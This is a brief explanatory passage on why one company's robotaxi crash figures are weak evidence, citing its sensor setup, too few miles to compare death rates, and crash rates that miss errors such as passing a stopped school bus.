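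These figures apply to one company's cars in the cities where it chose to operate. The cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras and use detailed maps, so the results are weak evidence about systems that rely on cameras alone. The cars have also driven too few miles to compare death rates. The US has about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one death would be expected over 56.7 million miles at the average human rate.

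Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. When a taxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the fleet's mileage rises but its crash count doesn't, so its crash rate falls slightly despite the error.
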